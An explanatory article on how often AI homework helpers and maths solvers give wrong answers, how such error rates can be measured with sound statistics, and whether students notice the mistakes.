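# How often AI homework helpers and maths solvers are wrong, and whether students notice

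## What AI homework helpers do and where an answer can go wrong

An AI homework helper is any generative AI tool (software that composes new text or images on request) that a student uses for schoolwork. Most run on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. Students ask these tools to solve equations, explain a topic, suggest an opening paragraph or check finished work. Many of the answers are right, but wrong ones have the same tidy layout of numbered steps and a final line, so a student who cannot already do the problem sees little that would help tell them apart.

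### Kinds of tool

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes a question on any subject and usually answers it outright. A photo solver, such as Photomath, reads a photo of a problem and returns a worked solution. An AI tutor, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, is a chatbot that its maker has instructed to give hints and feedback instead of finished answers.

Computer algebra systems, such as Maple and Mathematica, are older than any of these. They rearrange symbols by fixed rules that their programmers wrote in advance, so they return w = 8 every time they are given 2(3w + 4) = 56. Their algebra rules don't work on a word problem about a rectangle until someone turns the problem into an equation.

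A pocket calculator also follows a fixed procedure, but it handles only numbers. A language model working without other tools relies on shortcuts it learned in training, which usually produce the right digits. Research cited in *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) traced models' arithmetic to a sparse set of these heuristics. The strongest models of late 2026 seldom get school-size sums wrong, but their method does not guarantee a correct answer. Their advantage over a calculator is that they can start from a problem written in words.

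Products increasingly mix the types. Teachoo's maker says it lets a student photograph a worksheet and then asks guiding questions about it, which makes it both a photo solver and an AI tutor. In November 2026 Google announced "Ask Math", a Gemini-powered feature for its Calculator app that takes questions in ordinary language, including homework equations, and shows the steps. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) tried it in *Here’s a demo of Google Calculator’s new Unit Conversion feature*, but it rejected their queries, apparently because Google reserves it for the Pixel 11 phone. In that app the keypad does fixed arithmetic while the box above it returns text from a language model, so anyone judging the tool needs to know which of the two produced an answer.

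### How many students use them

The most recent of three American surveys that give the scale of use is *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology. The survey organisation NORC questioned 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2026, and 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points. Of the users, 25% sometimes used an AI answer unchanged (roughly one in six of all teenagers), 35% took an answer and fixed it using what they knew, and 43% used AI to check an answer they had already worked out. They could choose more than one option. Students who check deserve as much attention as those who copy, because a student who checks correct work against a wrong answer may change it to match. Only 26% of all the teenagers had ever discussed with a teacher in class how to tell whether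 information from AI is accurate or trustworthy.

Among the users in the same survey, 68% used multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% used AI tutors, or about 48% and 10% of all teenagers. Evidence about a carefully built tutor therefore describes a small part of what students do. The questionnaire had no separate category for photo solvers, so their share is unclear.

RAND, an American research institute, asked a panel of students aged 12 to 29, from middle school to college, about homework in particular (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026, *More Students Use AI for Homework*). The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to the press release in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*. Middle-school use rose from 30% to 46%. Press accounts differ slightly on high-school use. The trade site K-12 Dive reports a rise from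 49% to 63%, while Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, gives the December figure as 60%.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and 43% for help with a maths problem (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. An earlier Pew survey found in 2024 that 26% had used one for schoolwork (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026), but that question covered only ChatGPT.

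The 54%, 62% and 70% figures are not comparable enough to show a trend, because Pew asked about chatbots, RAND included college students, and Common Sense Media counted writing assistants and use in class. Answers about whether students turn to AI before a person can also depend on how the question is worded. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reported in June that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds in another Common Sense Media survey said they would turn to a chatbot for schoolwork before a trusted adult. But when the May survey asked teenagers what they usually do first when stuck, 10% named an AI tool and a further 12% named a web search with an AI summary.

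### One problem, followed from the page to the student

Suppose a student photographs this worksheet problem and sends it to a homework helper: "The length of a rectangle is 4 cm more than twice its width, and its perimeter is 56 cm. Find the length." If the width is w, the length is 2w + 4, and the perimeter gives 2(w + 2w + 4) = 56, or 6w + 8 = 56. So w is 8 and the correct answer is 20 cm. The helper produces its answer in six stages, though in many current tools a single model carries out most of them, with no visible boundaries between them.

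An answer can go wrong because of the photo. If a fold in the paper hides the word "twice", the tool solves a different problem, in which the length is 4 cm more than the width. It correctly finds 16 cm for that problem, and nothing in the solution looks odd. In *MathReal*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 phone photographs of school maths questions with figures and sorted their flaws into 14 types, including blur, glare, shadow, rotation and stray handwriting. They also found clean images for 175 of the questions. With the clean images, the share of sub-questions answered correctly rose by 12.0 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may cope better. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reports that some blurred photographs of handwritten submissions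 were ambiguous even to the course staff.

**Transcription.** The photograph is complete, but the tool reads 56 as 50. It then gets a width of 7 cm and a length of 18 cm, again whole numbers. *CHECK-MAT* (2025) calls this error propagation in grading, where a misread symbol becomes faulty input for all the reasoning that follows. Feng and colleagues separated reading from mathematical ability by supplying the question as typed text alongside the photograph. Grok 4 got 5.4% of sub-questions right from the photographs alone and 57.7% with the typed text, so most of its errors on the photographs alone came from weak reading rather than weak mathematics.

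A model's knowledge of arithmetic can also make it misread an equation. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama built false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from real people's recorded pen strokes and asked models to copy them. Models sometimes wrote 333, the correct product, although they could read the same 5 when asked for that digit alone. On clean images, ten models with downloadable weights made such corrections in 1.0% to 10.4% of their readings of false equations. When the same kind of equation was typed as text, none did so in more than 0.7%. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, still made these corrections with its thinking mode on, which had it work through the task before answering. The corrections are mostly harmless when the question is printed, and may even help with a smudged digit. They are a serious fault when a student photographs their own working to have it checked, because the model can correct the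 student's mistake while reading it, before it starts checking.

**Interpretation.** The tool now has every word of the problem, but it reverses the relationship and writes the width as twice the length plus 4. It solves that equation correctly and reports a length of 8 cm. This is a set-up error, a correct calculation on a wrongly translated problem. A careful reader might notice that the rectangle is now wider than it is long, but most problems have no such clue. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classified the errors in models' worked solutions and found that misunderstood problems, faulty logic and faulty algebra were frequent, while gaps in mathematical knowledge were rare.

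**Calculation.** The tool sets up the right equation, 2(3w + 4) = 56, but expands it as 6w + 4 = 56 and gets a length of 21⅓ cm. The share of errors that come from calculation depends on how the problem is presented. In *GSM8K-V* (2025), which showed primary-school word problems as pictures, mistakes in building or computing the equation made up only 2.6% of GPT-4o's errors, because the model had nearly always gone wrong earlier, in reading the scene or working out what it meant. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, arithmetic and algebra accounted for 23.2% of reasoning errors. Feng and colleagues examined 100 failures from each of two strong 2025 models on their photographs and attributed 40% to 50% to misread text or figures, over a third to reasoning, and few to calculation.

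The tool finds the width, w = 8, but then gives 8 cm as the length. About 6.3% of the solutions in the 2026 classification reached the right conclusion but failed to carry it into the final answer. A worked solution can also contain a false line and still end with the correct answer, 20 cm. This is a step error, and it causes harm when the student imitates the false line on the next problem.

A student can end up with a wrong answer even when the tool is right at every stage and answers 20 cm. A student who overlooked the word "twice" and got 16 may conclude that the tool made a mistake and keep 16. Another may skim the solution, see "w = 8" halfway down and copy that.

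The reversed equation and the mistake in the last line both produced 8 cm, so a wrong final answer does not by itself show which stage failed. The remedy depends on the stage, and a better photograph would have prevented the error in the first case but not in the last.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose, treating many small choices as one, that a model gives the right equation for the rectangle a probability of 95% and the reversed one 5%. About one run in twenty then starts from the reversed equation, and the error usually carries through the rest of the solution because the model builds each new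 line on the lines before it.

Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the reversed equation falls from 5% to 0.05² ÷ (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.3%, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely fragment. A low temperature makes a tool more consistent, but this helps only if the most likely answer is right. If the reversed equation is the most likely, a tool set to 0 will produce it every time. Students seldom see this setting. The answers they get also vary with the wording of the question and what came earlier in the conversation. A single trial, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about a tool.

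The model behind the product matters more. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked three commercial models to copy true handwritten equations, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each reproduced about 94% of them exactly. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company as Sol, reproduced 27%, partly because much of its output was not in the form of an equation.

Companies commonly reserve their strongest models, or higher usage limits on them, for paying customers, so the model a student gets can depend on whether they have a subscription. Google has offered students a free year of its paid Gemini Pro plan, according to Tom's Guide's *Google is giving students a free year of Gemini Pro*. Two classmates who both use Gemini may therefore be working with different models, and a school that tests only the paid version has not tested what its pupils use at home on free accounts.

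Some tools also give the model a calculator or let it run code. The model writes an expression, a conventional program evaluates it, and the result goes back into the answer. This removes nearly all slips like the 6w + 4 one, as long as the model uses the tool for that step. It doesn't correct errors from earlier stages, so if the model has reversed an equation, the calculator will still solve the reversed version.

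### Terms for errors and for what students do about them

Most of the examples below use the same rectangle, whose true length is 20 cm. The number of errors counted depends on whether the marker checks only the final answer or also the steps. A solution that contains a false step but still ends in "20 cm" is counted as wrong only if the marker checks the steps.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
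| Error rate | The share of a tool's responses that are wrong under a stated marking rule | 6 wrong final answers to 100 problems: 6% |
| Step error | A mistake inside a worked solution, whether or not the final answer is right | The line 6w + 4 = 56, followed all the same by "20 cm" |
| Set-up error | A correct calculation on a wrongly translated problem | Solving the reversed equation without a slip |
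| False acceptance | A student judges a wrong answer to be right | Ticking 18 cm |
| False rejection | A student judges a right answer to be wrong | Crossing out 20 cm |
| Undetected error rate | The error rate multiplied by the share of errors that students miss | An error rate of 6%, with half the errors missed: 3% |
| Verification burden | The time, knowledge and effort needed to find out whether an AI answer is right | Adding up the four sides, which takes seconds for a student who knows what a perimeter is |
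| Trust | A student's belief that a tool's answers are right | "It never gets geometry wrong" |
| Reliance | Acting on a tool's answers, whatever one believes about them | Copying 20 cm late at night while doubting it |
| Calibration | The match between how confident someone is and how often they are right | Feeling 80% sure of each of ten answers and getting eight right |
| Offloading | Handing a tool the thinking that a task was set to exercise | Asking for the equation when the exercise was to write one |
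| Majority vote | Asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer | Replies of 20, 20, 8, 20 and 18 give 20 |

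## Measuring how often a solver gives a wrong answer

Published error rates for AI models on maths and physics problems range from 3% or less to over 90%. Both extremes can be accurate, because each figure describes one model answering one set of problems under one marking rule. To measure the error rate for a particular class, a tester has to choose problems similar to the class's homework and settle on one model and one way of presenting the problems to it. The tester also needs to ask at least some questions more than once, decide in advance what counts as wrong, and report how much the result could vary by chance.

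### Choosing the problems

The sample should come from the work that students do. A teacher could list every problem assigned to one year group in a term and draw 100 of them at random. Collecting only problems on which somebody noticed a mistake would give a much higher error rate than the solver has on real homework.

Zhang and Graf (2025) wanted errors to study, so in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* they used problems that models were likely to get wrong. They generated 10 problems from each of three templates. The first template asked for the product of two five-digit numbers. The second gave the sum and product of two two-digit numbers and asked for the numbers, which leads to a quadratic equation. The third asked for positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 5y² (one solution is x = 10 and y = 20). Four models, the newest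 from early 2025, attempted each problem three times without a calculator. The table gives each model's number of correct final answers out of 30 for each template.

| Model | Multiplying five-digit numbers | Numbers from their sum and product | Whole-number equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

GPT-4o got 93% of the multiplications wrong but only 17% of the sum-and-product problems, which are the closest of the three types to school algebra. An average over the columns would hide this difference. A model built to reason at length can also do worse than a plainer one. DeepSeek-R1 got 4 multiplications right and DeepSeek-V3 got 28, a gap Zhang and Graf attribute to R1 re-examining intermediate steps too much.

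Long multiplication is an unusually hard test for a model working alone. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) scored the difficulty of a product by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose and was often near zero above 100, even though the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. A product such as 6 × 8 scores 4, so most homework arithmetic is at the easy end of the scale, while Zhang and Graf's multiplications are close to the hard end.

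A model's score can also be too high if the questions were in its training data. Well-known tests have circulated online for years, often with their answers. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using 21 physics questions on relative motion that nobody had yet put online. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving 13 models 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangulated frames used in bridges and roofs. The researchers took 98 of the problems from textbooks and wrote the other 102 themselves. The median model scored only 1.8 percentage points higher on the textbook problems, but one scored 9 points higher. A score on textbook exercises may therefore be too optimistic for a teacher who writes new worksheets, and testing the tool on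 those worksheets would give a better estimate.

The tester also needs a reliable answer key, because a mistake in the key can make a right answer look wrong or a wrong answer look right. Apostolakis and colleagues solved each problem by two independent methods and then had a person check it. Real homework photographs with trustworthy answers are much scarcer than those without. Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VisTIRA*, had about 303,000 real homework-style images but no answers. For their main set they kept only the images, a little under half, on which two different solution methods, both run by GPT-4o, gave the same answer. This filter discards many of the problems GPT-4o found hard, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the model makes the same mistake twice.

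### Fixing the model and the form of the question

A product name such as "ChatGPT" does not identify what someone tested. The four OpenAI models in the truss study included those with the highest and lowest error rates, GPT-5.6 Luna at 35.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 3.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in the same month as Luna, July 2026, and had an error rate of 4.5%. A test record should give the exact version, the date, the type of account and whether the model could run code.

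A solver's accuracy also depends on its settings. Tufino and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 answered 73% of questions correctly with its reasoning (or thinking) mode off and 85–86% with it on. Accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a question about a pendulum in free fall, but stayed near zero at every setting on another question.

Newer or larger models don't always make fewer errors. The light and fast Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on the same physics questions, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89%. In the truss results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 91.5%, though the two ran at different effort settings. Results also go out of date quickly. Google released the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues tested, then withdrew it less than four months later, so nobody can now repeat that test exactly.

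A measurement needs to specify the whole system that produces the answer, which may use a model more than once. Zhang and Graf tried a set-up in which two agents exchanged messages about each problem and checked each other's work. Out of 30 problems of each type, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 2 to 14 on multiplications, from 8 to 15 on whole-number equations and from 25 to 30 on sum-and-product problems. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 21 to 30 on the equations. These are large gains for unchanged models, although the GPT-4o pair still got more than half of the multiplications wrong.

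The test input should match what students send. If they photograph worksheets, the tester should too, preferably with a similar phone and in similar light. Feng and colleagues' comparison of photographs with clean images, described earlier, found a difference of about 12 percentage points for two 2025 models. Wording can matter as much. In one of Tufino and colleagues' questions, the English translation used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", it chose the right answer in 80%. If a teacher rewords a worksheet question before testing it, the result may apply only to the reworded version.

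Testers must also choose between using the app or website and using the developers' interface, or API, through which a program sends questions straight to a model. The API makes it easy to ask thousands of questions under fixed settings. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary web pages to copy real use. The web page is the better choice for judging a tool that pupils will open in a browser, even though the company can change the system behind it without notice.

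### Asking the same question again

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a tester may want to ask each question several times. Deutsch and Oca (2026) did this in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. They used 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test of electricity and magnetism. They sent GPT-5.1 a screenshot of each question 100 separate times through the API and allowed it to reply only with a letter from A to E. It was right in 76% of the mechanics replies (1,525 of 2,000) and 57% of the electricity replies (1,485 of 2,600).

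The errors behind those averages were spread unevenly across the questions. In mechanics, the model answered 11 questions correctly all 100 times and another three 98 times. It got three others wrong every time, and on two of those it always gave the same wrong letter. Its results varied much only on the remaining three, where 131 of 300 answers were right. In electricity, it always got 11 questions right and two wrong, and it averaged about 30% on the other 13.

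A student who doubts an answer often asks again. This can expose an error if the second answer differs from the first. But if the solver makes the same mistake every time, asking again won't expose it, and taking a majority vote of the answers won't correct it. Seeing the same wrong answer two or three times even makes it look more trustworthy.

Tufino and colleagues found a stable error of this kind in GPT-5.2. In their question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it, and the student has to say how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. The two motions are at right angles, so the drone moves faster as seen from the boat than as seen from the bank. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the relative speed is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second. About 84% of first-year physics students chose the right option. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning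 mode off, chose the same wrong option in all 30 runs. Its written descriptions show that it misread the drone's direction in the picture, then applied the correct physics to the wrong scene.

Repeating questions does much less to make the overall error rate more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the gain for a test whose questions range evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score (its squared uncertainty) by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. On the same assumptions, 400 answers to 400 different problems leave half as much variance as four answers to each of 100 problems. A tester with limited time should therefore spend most of it on new problems and repeat only some of them, to see how many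 of the errors are stable.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

The simplest rule is to mark only the final answer, but the tester must still decide how to treat rounded, partly correct and missing answers. Apostolakis and colleagues accepted a number within 1% of the true value, required every quantity in a problem to be right, and counted a missing reply as an error. Their tolerance would pass a circumference of 31.4 cm when the true value is 31.416 cm, while a rule that demands all the digits would fail it. If a language model does the marking, it can add errors of its own. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, the model sometimes miscalculated when comparing a rounded decimal with an exact fraction, and marked correct work wrong.

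Partial credit can make a solver's error rate look much lower than it would if only final answers counted. Donaldson and colleagues gave marks for each stage of a solution, as in a university exam. One question, worth 11 marks, ended by asking for the direction of an electric current. Almost every model they tested between November 2024 and February 2025 scored 10 marks (90.9%) because it did the calculation correctly and then gave the wrong direction. Those models' error rate on that question was 9% by marks but 100% by final answer, which is the part a student might copy.

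To mark the working as well, Zhang and Graf divided each solution into steps and labelled each one. A "procedural error" is a slip in copying, arithmetic or algebra. A "conceptual error" is a misuse of an idea or a misreading of the problem. An "impasse" is a point where the solution cannot continue. Every other step is "conditionally correct", meaning correct given the steps before it. In the rectangle problem from the previous section, turning 2(3w + 4) = 56 into 6w + 4 = 56 is a procedural error. The next line, 6w = 52, is conditionally correct, so the marker penalises the slip only once.

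Procedural slips were the most common errors. Conceptual errors were rarer and appeared mainly in the whole-number equations. Some solutions had a wrong final answer but no step coded as faulty, which suggests that the coding missed some errors. The o1 model assigned the codes, and a human expert reviewed 70 of them. Agreement with the expert was 0.74 for o1 and 0.37 for GPT-4o, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The expert was checking labels already assigned, which tends to raise agreement, so the step results are less reliable than the counts of final answers.

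A solver can also give the right answer with wrong working, which is easy to miss. One of Tufino and colleagues' questions showed a container of liquid sliding down a frictionless slope. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option in all 30 runs but described the picture wrongly in 23 of them. If only the final answer is marked, its error rate on that question is 0%, yet a student who read the explanations would usually have read a false description. Deutsch and Oca's letters-only format can't detect this kind of error. It also doesn't resemble homework help, where a student normally asks to see the working.

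For most purposes, a teacher can mark all the final answers and then read the full working for a random sample, including some with correct answers. The two results should be kept separate, because a combined figure would have no clear meaning.

### Putting an interval around the result

If a teacher tests a tool on 100 different problems, once each, and it gets 6 wrong, the best single estimate of its error rate is 6%. But another 100 problems from the same worksheets might have produced 3 errors or 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many people ran the same test on new samples of problems and each calculated an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true error rate.

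For a test of this size, a good choice is the Wilson score interval. Let p be the share of answers that were wrong, n the number of problems, and z the number 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.06, n is 100 and z² is 3.84. The midpoint is (0.06 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384, or 0.0763. The distance from the midpoint to each end is 1.96 × √(0.000564 + 0.000096) ÷ 1.0384, or 0.0485. The interval therefore runs from 2.8% to just under 12.5%, or about 3% to 12%. The tool might be wrong on as few as one problem in 36 or as many as one in 8.

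Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.3% to 10.7% for the same result. Miller recommends this approach for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it understates the uncertainty in small evaluations. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem grows with fewer questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 15 right-or-wrong questions, a standard textbook interval contained the true value 72% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson's.

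The simpler formula fails when the tool makes no mistakes. For 0 wrong in 100, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the tool perfect. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 3.7%. The upper limit has to be about that high because a tool that is wrong on 3% of problems still has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 right in a row. Even at that error rate, a student who sent the tool 20 separate problems would have a 46% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, if the errors were independent. Testing 300 problems without finding an error would still leave an upper limit of about 1.3%.

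The formula assumes that results are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. Treating Deutsch and Oca's 2,000 mechanics replies as independent would give an interval of about 74% to 78% correct. But there were only 20 questions, and for most of them the hundredth reply added almost nothing to the first. Miller's remedy is to average the replies to each question and calculate the uncertainty from those averages. Applied to Deutsch and Oca's published counts, this gives an interval of roughly 59% to 93%, and by Bowyer and colleagues' argument even that is probably too narrow for 20 questions. The test therefore measures GPT-5.1's accuracy on those particular questions much more precisely than its accuracy on mechanics in general.

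Related questions cause the same difficulty. A worksheet may ask five questions about one graph, and a tool that misreads the graph may get all five wrong. Miller found that in one reading test, where several questions shared each passage, the correct uncertainty was about three times the figure calculated as if the questions were independent. If 100 sub-questions come from 20 graphs, the effective size of the test may be much closer to 20 than to 100.

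Comparing two tools is easier if both answer the same problems. Suppose tool A gets 6 of 100 wrong and tool B gets 14 wrong. Their separate Wilson intervals, about 3% to 12% and 9% to 22%, overlap, so the totals alone leave it unclear whether A is better. Now suppose both tools got the same 5 problems wrong. Then there was 1 problem that only A got wrong and 9 that only B got wrong. If the tools were equally good, each of those 10 problems would be as likely to be A's error as B's, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen only about 2% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence that A is better. A school choosing between products should therefore keep the result for each problem as well as the totals.

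### Everyday calculations and research-level mathematics

The much-quoted ORCA test seems to show that chatbots are poor at everyday maths. According to Digital Watch's *Best AI chatbot for maths accuracy revealed in new benchmark*, researchers gave five chatbots 500 problems. Gemini got 63% right, Grok 62.8%, DeepSeek 52%, ChatGPT 49.4% and Claude 45.2%. Average accuracy on the physics questions was below 40%, and DeepSeek got barely one in ten right in biology and chemistry. Most errors were calculation slips or bad rounding. The headline claim of a 40% chance of a wrong answer fits only the best two, which were wrong about 37% of the time. The average error rate across all five was about 46%.

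ORCA tested earlier chatbots, and its results seem at first hard to reconcile with what models can do now. FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 maths problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, they range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge even winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The conditions behind the main results differ in several ways.

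| Source | Models | Problems and input | Marking | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, in Digital Watch | Five chatbots, versions not stated | 500 everyday calculations | Not stated | 45–63% |
| Deutsch and Oca | GPT-5.1 | 46 physics questions, as screenshots | One letter | 76% mechanics, 57% electricity |
| Donaldson and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1, late 2025 | 18 typed university physics problems | Share of marks | 98–100% by topic |
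| Donaldson and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1, late 2025 | 15 university physics problems that need a diagram | Share of marks | 94–96% by topic |
| Apostolakis and colleagues | 13 models, 2026 | 200 truss problems with diagrams | Every quantity right, within 1% | 64.5–97.0% |
| FrontierMath, in Todd | Best result by September 2026 | Advanced mathematics | Known answers | 94% |

**Older or weaker models.** A model's age explains much of the difference in error rates. Donaldson and colleagues gave successive models the same ten electromagnetism questions. ChatGPT-4o earned 56% of the marks in late 2024, and o3-mini-high earned 91% in early 2025. On FrontierMath, the best score more than doubled in about nine months. ORCA's percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for models in late 2026. Models of the same age can also differ widely. The truss study found error rates of 4.5% and 35.5% for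 two models released in the same month. The FrontierMath figure is also the best that any model achieved, while students get whichever model their app provides.

Pictures cause some errors, as the drone question shows, but they probably explain only part of the low GPT-5.1 scores. When Donaldson and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 on problems that could not be solved without the diagram, it still earned 94% to 96% of the marks, only 3 to 5 percentage points below its results on typed problems. The gap is approximate because the two sets contained different questions, but it is far too small to account for a 43% error rate in electricity.

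A likelier cause is that Deutsch and Oca's format kept the model from working through the problems. They allowed only a single letter as the reply and set the temperature to 1.0. Tufino and colleagues report that OpenAI's API does not accept a temperature setting when GPT-5.2's reasoning is at medium or high. If the same was true of GPT-5.1, the model probably answered with little or no reasoning, though Deutsch and Oca do not state the reasoning setting. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's score by 12 to 13 points. Deutsch and Oca's figures therefore probably overstate how often ChatGPT-5.1 would be wrong if a student asked it for a worked solution.

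The calculation and rounding errors in ORCA are what one would expect from models doing arithmetic without a calculator, and Balter and colleagues' results fit this explanation too. It is plausible but not confirmed, because Digital Watch does not report whether the chatbots could run code. Running code would not have helped much with Deutsch and Oca's questions, which test ideas and involve little arithmetic. Khaki and colleagues trained a small model on homework images in two ways, with and without steps that run code. On 5,000 test images, the version that ran code got 38.0% right and the other got 34.2%. Running code left most of the errors in place, so most of them were probably not simple miscalculations.

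Strict marking could count a sensibly rounded answer as wrong, and ORCA reportedly found many rounding mistakes. How much of the 46% this explains depends on the tolerance ORCA allowed, which Digital Watch does not give. But strictness alone doesn't produce low scores, since GPT-6 Astra reached 97.0% on the truss problems under an all-or-nothing rule.

Zhang and Graf's lowest scores are clearly explained by the use of problems chosen to be hard. That can't explain the contrast with FrontierMath, which also uses problems chosen to be hard. The two sets are difficult in different ways. Multiplying two five-digit numbers is tedious for a person and trivial for a calculator, but GPT-4o could barely do it. Advanced mathematics is hard for nearly everyone, yet the best models now solve most of the FrontierMath set. How hard a problem seems to a teacher is therefore a poor guide to whether a given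 model will get it right.

The model's age and the room it had to write out its working look like the strongest of these explanations, although the choice of problems looks decisive in Zhang and Graf's case. No study in the table varies all the conditions on one set of problems, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap each condition explains. A 94% score on advanced mathematics does not mean that a tool will misread 6% or fewer of photographed worksheets.

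### Homework conditions that lack current figures

The most obvious gap is that nobody appears to have measured how often current models give wrong answers to photographed school homework. Feng and colleagues tested models on such photographs, but those models date from 2025. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama used late-2026 models, but asked them to copy handwritten equations, not solve them. Apostolakis and colleagues gave recent models problems with diagrams, but these were university engineering problems with typed questions.

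These studies also provide little evidence about free accounts and ordinary app settings. Most used the API with settings that the researchers chose. Donaldson and colleagues used the web pages, but in late 2025 and with prompts that told the model to act as a "top physics student" and listed the marks available. Few students write prompts like that. None of the studies here tested a commercial photo solver, which may combine a language model with a conventional algebra program, so we can't assume the results apply to one.

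The studies also posed each question complete and in a fresh conversation, whereas students leave out half of a question, paste in three at once, or return to an earlier one after a long exchange about something else. Nearly all the recent figures come from mathematics and physics, much of it at university level. ORCA included chemistry, biology and economics, but its age makes those figures a weak guide to current tools.

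A school can fill part of this gap for its own pupils by having them photograph 100 randomly chosen homework problems on their own phones and submit them through their usual accounts. This tests the photographs, the app and the account together. If the error rate were around 6%, the confidence interval would be about 10 percentage points wide. The test could therefore distinguish a tool that gets one problem in twenty wrong from one that gets one in three wrong, but not from one that gets one in ten wrong.

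## Measuring errors in feedback on a student's own work

Students also use homework helpers to check work they have already done. A tool that can solve every problem on a worksheet may still approve an incorrect attempt or find fault with a correct one.

### Why judging an attempt is a different task

A tool needs only one valid method to solve the rectangle problem and get 20 cm. To check a student's attempt, it has to read the student's work, follow the student's method, and find the line where the work went wrong. Suppose the student makes the slip described earlier, writing 6w + 4 = 56, and gets 21⅓ cm. A tool that has the correct answer can reject 21⅓ by comparison. To give useful feedback, it would also have to tell the student that the 4 needed doubling and that the later steps were sound.

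Comparison can miss errors or reject correct work. If the tool compares only final answers, it misses any error in the working that still leads to 20 cm. If it compares the student's working with its own, it may reject a correct equation that is written differently. For example, a student who calls the length L might write 2(L + (L − 4)/2) = 56, which gives L = 20 but doesn't match 2(3w + 4) = 56.

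Wrong work is also harder to predict than correct work. Most correct attempts at the rectangle problem contain one of a few equations, but a wrong attempt can contain almost anything. A model that knows the problem can therefore guess much of what is on a correct page, even if it reads the handwriting badly. Those guesses fail for students who made mistakes, who have the most to gain from a check.

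### How to audit a tool's feedback

The audit needs real student attempts, preferably photographed or typed as students would send them, because mistakes an adult makes up may be neater and easier to spot. Two teachers should mark each attempt separately, without seeing the tool's feedback, and then settle their differences. Some disagreement is normal. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that human graders often differed on borderline or unconventional answers.

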